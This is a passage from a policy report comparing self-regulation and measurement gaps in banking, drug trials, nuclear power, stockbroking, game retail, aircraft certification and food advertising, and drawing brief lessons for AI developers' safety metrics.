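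*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that in the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often. In the paper's first draft (2014), a fall of one standard deviation was followed by three times as many of these excess losses. A turbulent market could both reduce a bank's capital and make an honest model fail, so this doesn't prove intent. But the paper also examined a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and the results there support the view that banks underreported partly to save capital. Underreporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

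### Naming the outcome of a drug trial in advance

A medical trial can measure dozens of things, including deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of an artery. If researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can present a failed trial as a success without misreporting any number.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all the later ones had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that asks researchers to name their main outcome beforehand.

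Registering a drug trial's main outcome in advance removes the advantage of measuring several outcomes and reporting any success. An AI developer gains the same advantage by running several tests and publishing any pass. By the usual statistical standard, a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on one outcome named in advance, but about a 22% chance of doing so on at least one of ten independent outcomes. Real outcomes are correlated, so the advantage is smaller for a worthless drug. It can be larger for a drug with a minor effect, such as lowering blood pressure without preventing any deaths.

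The later trials suggest what researchers could have done with this freedom. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present those as the main results, the success rate might have been close to 50%, not far from the earlier trials' 57%. The choice could also have changed the result of the Coronary Drug Project, one of the older trials. It found no reduction in deaths over its original follow-up period, but a later, unplanned analysis would have found a significant reduction with niacin, one of the drugs it tested.

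### Why the comparison cannot prove the cause

The registered trials all came after the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Standard care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute became more closely involved in designing trials, and journals began to demand fuller reporting. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop.

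The trial data rule out some other explanations. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo barely changed, so the later treatments were not tested against stronger alternatives. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should, if anything, have made favourable results more likely.

The trials' main outcomes also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure or the condition of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are easier to improve than death rates, so this change alone would have lowered the success rate. But among the trials whose main outcome was illness or death, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

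Success rates can fall for other reasons too. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, a study of 35 fertility trials, found that the share without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after the change in the heart trials. Only five of the trials were from the first period, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Large trials of all kinds often find no significant benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

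A stronger test would compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments in the same years. Still, registration probably explains part of the drop, given how large it was and that 12 trials had other favourable results.

A metric named in advance can still be a poor one. In one of the two successful trials after 2000, the main outcome set in advance was the thickness of an artery wall. The treatment improved that measure, but it did not reduce heart attacks or deaths, and patients who received it had more side effects.

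### Which checks catch which problem

| Gap | Main cause | What exposed or prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke readings in Gujarat | Lying | Repeating the same measurement |
| Volkswagen's nitrogen oxides | Fraud, through concealed tuning to the test | Measuring on the road |
| CO2 from petrol and diesel cars | Largely legal tuning to the test | Drivers' fuel records and on-board meters |
| CO2 from plug-in hybrids | Choice of metric | On-board meters |
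| Risk of German loans | Banks' discretion over their own estimates | Actual defaults and other banks' estimates |
| Results of heart trials | Probably, in part, choice of metric | Naming the outcome in advance |

Back-checks were enough to expose the gap in Gujarat because the auditors had reported false readings. In most of the other cases, the reported number was a genuine result of the official procedure, so finding the gap required a different kind of measurement, preferably one closer to the harm.

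Publishing a test in advance stops a firm from choosing a convenient metric later, but also tells it what to tune for. European carmakers could not switch tests after seeing their results, but they had years to prepare for the test they knew. A regulator can reduce this problem by fixing the rule and the pass mark in advance while keeping the exact test conditions unpredictable. The EU has partly done this. Traffic makes each road test slightly different, and the EU's new methods for detecting defeat devices include surprise tests and modified road tests of cars already in use.

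## Case histories: nuclear operators, stockbrokers, video games and aircraft certification

A case history can show a mechanism working, such as executives losing their jobs over a bad safety grade, but not how often it works, because writers tend to choose cases that ended in striking success or disaster. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recommends that oil companies learn from how American nuclear operators police themselves.

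But the same chapter describes two voluntary schemes that failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began letting large investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged how a fall in house prices would affect them. Electric utilities relied on their own plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the EPA held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Conclusions about self-regulation drawn from only one of these cases would depend heavily on which case was chosen.

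### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

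The utilities pay for INPO, and its board consists mainly of their chief executives. Members help to develop its standards, but INPO has the final say, according to a presentation by Wallace for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. When some members challenged INPO in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and gave it more authority.

When the oil spill commission studied INPO, INPO was sending a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their findings. They watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, training and how the plant's staff corrected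 their own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to just tick boxes.

Each site then gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1.

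The grades also affect costs, because the industry's mutual insurer reads them at INPO's office and charges plants with better grades lower premiums. An operator that left INPO, which none had ever done, would have to satisfy the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and could lose its insurance.

INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants and can close them. Together they forced major changes at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, so they scheduled more inspections and set out their concerns in letters. The NRC ordered a shutdown in response to these concerns. When the company submitted a plan for restarting the plant,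 a panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Companies accept this treatment because an accident at one plant threatens them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed history of INPO, describes how utilities that had kept to themselves before Three Mile Island united against the threat from the unsafe ones among them. Rees considers the result a surprising success for self-regulation.

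### What happened to plant performance

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show by themselves whether INPO works. The United States has had none since Three Mile Island, as Camacho (2026) notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. If about 100 reactors ran for 45 years (4,500 reactor-years), each with a 1 in 1,500 chance of a meltdown per year, the expected number of meltdowns would be three, but there would still be a 5% chance of none. The clean record is therefore only just consistent with a risk of one meltdown every 15 years.

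*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied a more common event, the unplanned shutdown, at 47 plants. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, a rapid automatic stop that puts heavy stress on equipment and so makes a serious accident more likely. The study estimated each plant's risk of an unplanned shutdown while it was running, adjusting for the time since its last refuelling and the length of its last stoppage. Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991. The plants that had started with the highest risk improved most.

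Plants often run better as their staff gain experience, but this improvement usually slows with age. Here it sped up as the plants entered their second decade, which fits the timing of the reforms after Three Mile Island. But INPO was only one of those reforms. The NRC also inspected plants more closely, demanded better training and control rooms, and in the late 1980s kept several plants closed for years. David and colleagues can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Researchers also can't compare INPO's members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care, because every utility joined at about the same time.

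Profit may explain some of the later improvement. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. These companies lose a great deal of money when a reactor stops. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates these changes with a 10% rise in operating performance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares reactors that were sold with those that were not, and finds that safety improved at the ones that were sold. They had fewer fires and malfunctions, for example, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Utilities in both groups belonged to INPO, so membership can't explain the difference. Hausman also warns that the profit motive probably helped only because a strict regulator could close unsafe plants.

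In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gave most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

The shutdown data also show how badly a plausible safety metric can mislead. In the years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's other reactor had the lowest risk of an unplanned shutdown among the 47, at a quarter of the average. That reactor had the same cooling valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent shutdowns.

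Peach Bottom suggests that inspectors can sometimes find problems that such numbers don't reflect. David and colleagues estimated that the shutdown risk of its two reactors was close to the average in 1980–1985, when INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems, and nearly twice the average in 1986–1991, when most plants had improved. This is only one plant, and the closure and restart may have caused some of the later trouble.

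### Grades that the public can't see

Outsiders can't test whether INPO's grades usually predict trouble, because INPO keeps the grades secret. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given it, and the NRC refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), ruling that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish.

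There is a reasonable case for secrecy. The reports draw on candid comments from plant employees, who might say less if campaigners and investors could read them. Public grades would also matter more to companies, giving them more reason to hide problems from the inspectors. But secrecy keeps the grades from people who live near the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

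In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the incident's lessons, a task force blamed the regulator (the NRC), the plant's owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on what they already knew.

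The NRC's public ratings were no more reliable. On the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the best-performing plants in the country and reported how serious the plant's corrosion was (Lochbaum, 2016, *Rapid Regulator Response*). Because the rating was public, outsiders could see that it was wrong, but they have no way to check INPO's grades for similar mistakes.

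Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. But only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others say they may join later. A start-up that stays out can benefit from the reputation that INPO's members have built, which is the free-riding that theory predicts. If the NRC reduces inspections for everyone because INPO's members behave well, such a company would face less scrutiny from both the NRC and INPO.

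### Stockbrokers under a government supervisor

American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body with much stronger formal powers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. It can investigate its members, judge their cases, fine them and exclude them. Exclusion is a severe penalty because most firms that trade securities for customers must belong to FINRA to do business, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out.

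The SEC supervises FINRA and has gradually taken more control of the rules and reviewed more of FINRA's decisions, a shift the Cato Institute describes as going from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". This arrangement is close to the one DeMarzo and colleagues modelled. According to Lawfare, supporters of a proposed AI regulator have used FINRA as their template.

Fines and exclusions have not stopped repeat misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used FINRA's public records on individual advisers from 2005 to 2015. They found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct and that this group was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found new ones in the industry, often at firms where misconduct was already more common.

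FINRA therefore let many offenders keep working, although the study can't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA. The records also include settled complaints, and a settlement doesn't always mean the adviser did something wrong. Still, because FINRA made the records public, outsiders could measure the problem, which would be impossible with INPO's grades.

In 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, argued that bodies like FINRA should be abolished because they are opaque, unaccountable and use powers that belong to the government. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes a similar argument, though it is more favourable to the model. Critics also worry about the industry's influence. The chairman of FINRA's board, for instance, is chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a brokerage group, according to FINRA's account of its 2026 conference.

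FINRA is moving some firms from an examination every four years to one every six, and now routinely gives notice of examinations, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. If misconduct is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait until the next examination rises from two years to three for these firms. FINRA also resolves more problems informally. Responding to an outside review of its enforcement, FINRA (2026) argues that a self-regulatory body needs a distinct approach, which includes listening to the industry's expertise and feedback.

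Longer gaps between examinations for some firms may free examiners to spend more time on riskier ones. But the change came during a wider push for deregulation, and theory predicts that an industry body will examine firms less often when it expects less government pressure. Future misconduct records could help show which explanation is right.

### Undercover shoppers in game shops

The US games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which gives video games age ratings. An M rating means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over. Many shops have a policy of not selling M-rated games to younger customers unless a parent is present. To check whether shops followed this policy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, repeatedly sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy the games.

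| FTC check | Share of children refused an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 16% |
| 2001 | 22% |
| 2003 | 31% |
| 2006 | 58% |
| 2008 | 80% |
| 2009 | 80% |
| 2010 | 87% |
| 2012 | 87% |

The checks covered 406 shops in the 2006 round, according to GameSpot's *FTC: M-rated sales to minors down*, and 253 in 2008, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games 80% Of The Time*. Chance could not plausibly explain a rise from 58% to 80% in samples of that size.

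The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, recalls in *FTC Survey* that the first result was an unpleasant surprise. The ESRB later worked with a council of large retailers and sent its own undercover shoppers to their stores twice a year. Kotaku reported that the ESRB's check in November 2007 found that shops followed their policies 76% of the time. The FTC's figure the next year was 80%, so the industry's own measurement was no more flattering than the government's. One likely reason is that the industry knew the FTC would measure the same thing, and both used the same survey firm.

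The FTC also checked cinemas and shops that sold films and music, so its checks can't fully explain the improvement. In the final round, shops refused 87% of the children who tried to buy M-rated games, while cinemas refused 76% of those who tried to see an R-rated film. Music shops turned away more than half of the children for the first time, according to the FTC. Games retailers may have done better because of the ESRB's extra checks, or because large chains found it easier to train and supervise their staff. In the FTC's 2006 round, national chains sold M-rated games to 35% of the children, and local or regional shops to 63%.

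The threat of regulation probably helped too. In 2008, for example, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would have fined shops $5,000 for selling games to children in breach of the ratings. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, which made similar laws much less likely to survive. Yet the refusal rate in 2012 was the same as in 2010, which suggests that shops weren't acting only to prevent such laws. By then, checking a customer's age may have become routine, or shops may still have feared bad publicity.

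These figures are good evidence of whether shops kept their promise. The FTC's test closely resembled an ordinary sale, since a cashier couldn't easily tell an undercover shopper from any other teenager. The FTC did not test whether the ESRB had given each game the right rating, or how many children played M-rated games that a parent or older friend had bought.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

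The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety rules for aircraft makers and must certify an airliner before they can sell it. But it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees do part of the certification on its behalf. Nearly all manufacturers have such an arrangement, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Company engineers know the aircraft best, and government agencies often can't pay enough to attract people with the same expertise. The drawback is that these employees represent the regulator but are paid by the company they are judging.

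Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The House of Representatives inquiry that followed, summarised in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), found that competition from Airbus's new A320neo had put Boeing under strong pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

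The people who were supposed to act for the FAA also felt that pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure", The New Daily (2020) reported. The committee also documented cases of representatives failing to pass on important information to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

Boeing did not give the FAA or its customers a simulator result that now looks especially important. Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In the simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem, and found the outcome "catastrophic". The rules didn't require Boeing to share this result. ASIS International notes in its summary of the findings that Boeing also didn't tell pilots that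 MCAS existed.

Boeing's silence about the simulator test was a form of selective reporting. The FAA based its standard on an assumption about pilots, and only Boeing knew of a test that contradicted it. A disclosure rule like the one the committee recommended might have revealed the result. More honest testing alone would not have helped, because the test had already found the danger.

Delegation was one failure. Another was that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). If so, replacing every company representative with a government engineer might not have been enough, because Boeing could still have appealed to the engineers' managers.

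The committee's majority staff wrote the final report, so it reflects one party's judgement about who was to blame, although the survey and the simulator result come from Boeing's own records. One aircraft also cannot show that delegation usually fails. Nearly every manufacturer used delegation, so the FAA also relied on it to certify many aircraft that had no comparable disaster.

### Who set the standard, who checked and who paid

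| | Who set the standard | Who measured | What failure cost | Effect of one failure on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | INPO, alongside the NRC's legal rules | INPO's teams and the NRC | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, lost jobs, closure | Severe, since one accident could threaten the whole industry |
| Stockbrokers | FINRA, under the SEC | FINRA | Fines, exclusion | Usually limited to some loss of public trust |
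| Game shops | The ESRB and the shops themselves | The FTC and the ESRB | Bad publicity | Moderate, since lax shops made a new law more likely |
| 737 MAX | The FAA | Largely Boeing, partly on the FAA's behalf | Two crashes, grounding, billions of dollars in losses | Probably small, since airlines could buy from Airbus |

Boeing had more to lose from a failure than any game shop and had to meet a government standard, but the crashes still happened. This may be partly because a delay would have cost Boeing sales immediately, while a crash was only a possibility. Game shops faced almost no formal penalty but improved a great deal, perhaps because the FTC kept returning and published what it found. The comparison shows that an independent standard and the threat of a costly failure are not enough when the regulator depends on the company for the facts. But four cases that differ in so many ways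 can't prove that outside measurement matters more than large losses.

The case for copying INPO in AI depends heavily on shared reputation. In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies are also hostages of one another and could follow the nuclear industry's example.

But AI developers lack some of the conditions that made INPO's work easier. The oil spill commission noted that nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of well-known designs, while oil companies keep moving to new locations and technologies. Oil companies also worry that inspectors from rival firms would learn their secrets, and that cooperation on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers resemble oil companies in all these respects. They release new models every few months and compete directly for customers,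 so a developer would have good reason to refuse inspection by a rival's engineers.

The commission still thought an oil industry safety institute could work if it supplemented government regulation and stayed separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. That group had long opposed stricter safety rules, and the commission doubted the public would trust any inspector under the group's control.

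## Reviews across many programmes, and who did the measuring

Reviewing every programme that meets stated criteria gives a more typical sample than picking striking cases. But reviewers also have to decide what counts as success, and some want a particular answer.

### Pooling studies of American programmes

The EPA spent $69 million, or 1.6% of its budget, on voluntary environmental programmes in 2007, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). To test whether such programmes work, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University carried out a meta-analysis, pooling the results of nine studies of American schemes that covered more than 30,000 firms. They found that participants did not improve their environmental performance significantly more than non-participants. EPOnline reports that participants did worse.

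The number of firms makes this result look more certain than it is. Suppose that nine equally large studies each have a chance error of about 6 percentage points, and that all nine also make the programme look 4 points worse than it was because struggling firms were the most eager to join. Averaging them reduces the chance error to about 2 points but leaves the 4-point bias unchanged. Pooling therefore helps little if the original studies did not correct for self-selection, which badly distorted the simple comparisons of Responsible Care members with other firms.

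Darnall and Sides also asked whether certification by an outside body makes a difference, but nine studies are too few to settle that. If, say, four of the programmes required certification and five did not, any difference between the two groups might come from their industries, their targets, or the kinds of firm that joined.

*The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviews studies of schemes that certify goods and services as produced in an environmentally friendly way. The review found 37 relevant studies, but judged that only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. Certification may therefore work in some places, but a certificate alone is weak evidence that a producer does less harm.

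### A charity's scores for 161 schemes

The largest of these reviews is *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. The RSPB searched Google and Google Scholar for terms such as "voluntary agreement" and "industry self-regulation", and included all 161 schemes that had enough published information to judge. Most were from Europe, North America and Australasia. About two-thirds dealt with environmental problems, and the rest with matters such as advertising, labelling and safety. The review excluded initiatives pursued by a single firm, the form that most AI safety metrics take.

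The RSPB scored each scheme on whether it met its targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how much of the industry took part. A scheme can fail to achieve much because of any one of these. In the review's own example, half of an industry's firms promise to cut a pollutant by 20%, and 80% of those firms keep the promise. If the firms are all alike and the rest do nothing, then

industry-wide cut = 20% × 50% × 80% = 8%.

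A press release could accurately report 80% compliance, although pollution fell by less than half of what the government wanted.

| | Share of schemes the RSPB could score | Share of those with a low score | What earned a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting targets | 91% | 64% | Meeting half of the targets or fewer |
| Ambition | 30% | 78% | Targets no better than business as usual, or too weak for the policy goal |
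| Participation | 52% | 57% | Half of the industry or less taking part |

82% of the schemes scored low on at least one of the three. The RSPB could score only 16% of the schemes (about 26) on all three, and just one of those avoided a low score.

The review has serious weaknesses. The RSPB did not assess the quality of its sources, which included press releases and companies' own reports. It also scored whether a policy goal was reached, not whether the scheme caused the result. A scheme could score well because a recession reduced pollution, or score badly even though pollution would have been higher without the scheme.

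The RSPB also had an interest in the result. It campaigns for laws to protect wildlife, and it wrote the review when the British government was telling departments to regulate only as a last resort. It chose the criteria, set the pass marks and did the scoring, much like a firm that grades itself, except that its incentive was to give low scores. Three outside academics did review a draft.

The RSPB's bleak conclusion doesn't seem to come from harsh scoring, which would be one sign of bias. The 82% figure counts a scheme as poor if it fails on a single measure, but the RSPB also calculated each scheme's average score, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. The median of those averages was zero, so at least half of the schemes scored low on everything the RSPB could assess. The charity also treated a target as met if the result came within 10% of it. A reviewer who favoured voluntary schemes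 might still have judged their ambition more kindly.

### Companies that defined healthy food

In 2006, large American food companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Members promised to advertise only healthier products in media aimed at children under 12, or not to advertise there at all. At first, each company used its own nutrition criteria to decide which of its products were healthier.

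Powell, Harris and Fox (2013) report that food companies' spending on marketing to children and adolescents fell from $2.1 billion in 2006 to $1.8 billion in 2009, a 19.5% drop after adjusting for inflation. But spending figures don't show whether the advertised food became healthier.

In 2013 the initiative introduced uniform criteria, with one set of limits for each type of food, and members adopted them from 2014. A cereal maker could no longer set a sugar limit to suit its own cereals. But *Nutrition Recommendations and the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative's 2014 Approved Food and Beverage Product List* explains that the industry still chose the limits, even though a working group of four federal agencies had written voluntary guidelines.

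Under uniform criteria, most of the products that members advertised on children's channels in 2017 were still high in sugar, fat or salt, according to earlier research summarised by Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023) in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*. The initiative tightened its criteria again in 2020. To examine what followed, Jensen and colleagues compared the list of products that members said they might advertise to children with audience data on the advertisements that children aged 6 to 11 saw on children's channels in 2021.

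Members complied almost perfectly with the initiative's own standard, since 99.8% of their advertisements were for brands with products on the list. Jensen and colleagues then scored the foods from 0 to 100 with a nutrition model that British regulators use. In Britain, companies may not advertise a food to children if it scores 62 or less.

| | Share of listed foods | Share of members' food advertisements seen | Median score, all listed | Median score, advertised |
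|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurts | 53% | 2% | 74 | 71 |
| Sweet snacks | 15% | 6% | 62 | 32 |
| Cereals | 13% | 62% | 46 | 46 |
| Savoury snacks | 7% | 9% | 38 | 38 |
| Meals | 5% | 20% | 68 | 68 |
| All foods | 100% | 100% | 68 | 46 |

The typical food on the list would have passed the British test, but the typical advertised food would have failed it. Similarly, plain water rose from none of the listed drinks in 2017 to 60% of them in 2020, but made up less than 1% of the drink advertisements children saw. Companies could improve the list by adding products they had no plans to advertise.

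The tighter criteria may have reduced the sugar in some foods. Listed yogurts and snacks contained less in 2020 than in 2017, but cereals, the most heavily advertised food, did not improve and were still about 31% added sugar by weight. A new rule requiring food labels to state added sugar took effect at about the same time, so Jensen and colleagues can't tell which change led companies to alter their recipes. Their data also identify brands rather than individual products, so some advertisements may have been for unlisted varieties. They favour government regulation of food marketing, but they didn't design the nutrition model they used, so it is harder to accuse them of choosing a standard that companies would fail.

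### How both sides' figures can be accurate

In 2013 Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein published a systematic review of food advertising to children in many countries. According to industry-sponsored reports, companies kept their promises very well, but independent researchers found that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food.

The industry's figures may have been accurate. Monitors hired by an alliance of multinational food companies, for instance, found that its members complied with their advertising commitments more than 90% of the time. The monitors checked whether companies had followed their own rules, while the independent researchers measured what children saw.

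Companies and researchers defined unhealthy food differently. Aprifel's *Junk food advertising to children* gives the example of a cereal company whose criteria let it advertise cereals containing up to 35 grams of sugar per 100 grams, while the scientific papers classed any cereal above 20 grams as unhealthy. The company would therefore report an advertisement for a cereal with 30 grams as compliant, even though the researchers would count it as unhealthy advertising.

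Pledges also usually covered only programmes in which children under 12 made up at least 35–50% of the audience, as the RSPB notes. Suppose a company moves an advertisement for sweets from a programme with 60,000 viewers, of whom 40,000 are children, to a family talent show with a million viewers, of whom 100,000 are children. The company complies with its pledge, but more than twice as many children see the advertisement. Other companies had made no pledge.

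To see how these differences add up, suppose the children in a town see 1,000 advertisements for food that researchers call unhealthy.

| Source of the unhealthy advertisements | Number | Breaks a pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that made no pledge | 300 | No |
| Pledge companies, during family programmes | 400 | No |
| Pledge companies, during children's programmes, for food their own criteria allow | 290 | No |
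| Pledge companies, during children's programmes, for food their own criteria forbid | 10 | Yes |

If the pledge companies also show 200 advertisements for healthy food during children's programmes, they comply in 490 cases out of 500, or 98%. Even perfect compliance would remove only 10 of the 1,000 unhealthy advertisements.

Independent researchers also choose how to define "unhealthy". With a sugar limit of 5 grams, they could have classed almost every cereal as unhealthy. Their advantage is that they don't sell cereal and they applied one definition to every company.

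A newer review, *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* of food to children, includes eleven studies whose results are unclear but may be the opposite of what the policies intended. In Mexico, for example, companies that had signed up to self-regulation advertised more ultra-processed food to children on the most popular channels than companies that had not. Self-selection could explain this, since a company that never advertises to children has little reason to sign a pledge about it. But someone who read only the compliance reports would not expect such results.

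### Government targets for salt, then a looser deal

Britain took a different approach to salt. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, set out to cut average intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. In 2006, after consulting the industry, it published salt targets for 85 types of food. The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory.

The agency tracked progress itself rather than relying on companies to report their own success. It kept a database of the salt in products and measured how much salt people ate, including salt added at the table, by analysing urine that volunteers collected over 24 hours. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011.

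In 2011 the government moved to the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which food companies signed pledges and reported on their own progress. The British Medical Association and the British Heart Foundation refused to take part because they considered the pledges too vague. The companies first committed to the existing targets for 2012, and the government published further targets in 2014, so critics are only partly right that the deal let the industry set its own targets.

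In 2019 a team of health researchers estimated that men's average daily salt intake had been falling by 0.20 grams a year before the deal and by 0.11 grams a year after it. For women, the estimated yearly fall slowed from 0.12 grams to 0.07. The researchers estimated that this slowdown had led to about 9,900 additional cases of heart disease and stroke in England by 2018, and would lead to another 26,000 by 2025 if nothing changed.

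Those numbers depend on the researchers' assumption that, without the deal, salt intake would have kept falling in a straight line. When they assumed that the decline would have slowed naturally, the projection for 2019–2025 dropped from 26,000 cases to 14,000. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes, a professor of cardiovascular physiology, calls the straight-line assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Graham MacGregor, a professor of cardiovascular medicine, calls the deal "a tragedy for public health", while Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist who has done paid work for food companies, suggests that salt reduction stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food.

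A more basic objection came a year later from the government's own survey. Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, found that salt intake fell between 2005/06 and 2008/09 and then stayed flat until 2018/19. If so, the deal can't have stopped the decline, which ended at least two years before the deal began. Action on Salt, which campaigns for less salt in food, also accepts in *Salt intake in the UK* that the results suggest no change after 2008/09.

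The two analyses disagree partly because they cover different years. The 2019 estimate started with a survey from 2000/01, when men ate 10.5 grams a day, which makes the earlier decline look longer and steeper. Its main analysis also included only two surveys after the change, in 2011 and 2014. Over those three years, the estimated slowdown amounts to about 0.27 grams a day for men. Ashford and colleagues planned for 565 complete urine samples to detect a larger change, of about 0.5 grams since the previous survey.

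Even the official figures have supported different conclusions at different times. After the 2014 survey, Public Health England reported that average salt intake had fallen from 8.8 grams in 2005/06 to 8.5 in 2011 and 8.0 in 2014, which made the period after the deal look better than the one before it. But the 2018/19 survey put intake at 8.4 grams. These surveys sample several hundred people, so chance can easily shift a single result by a few tenths of a gram.

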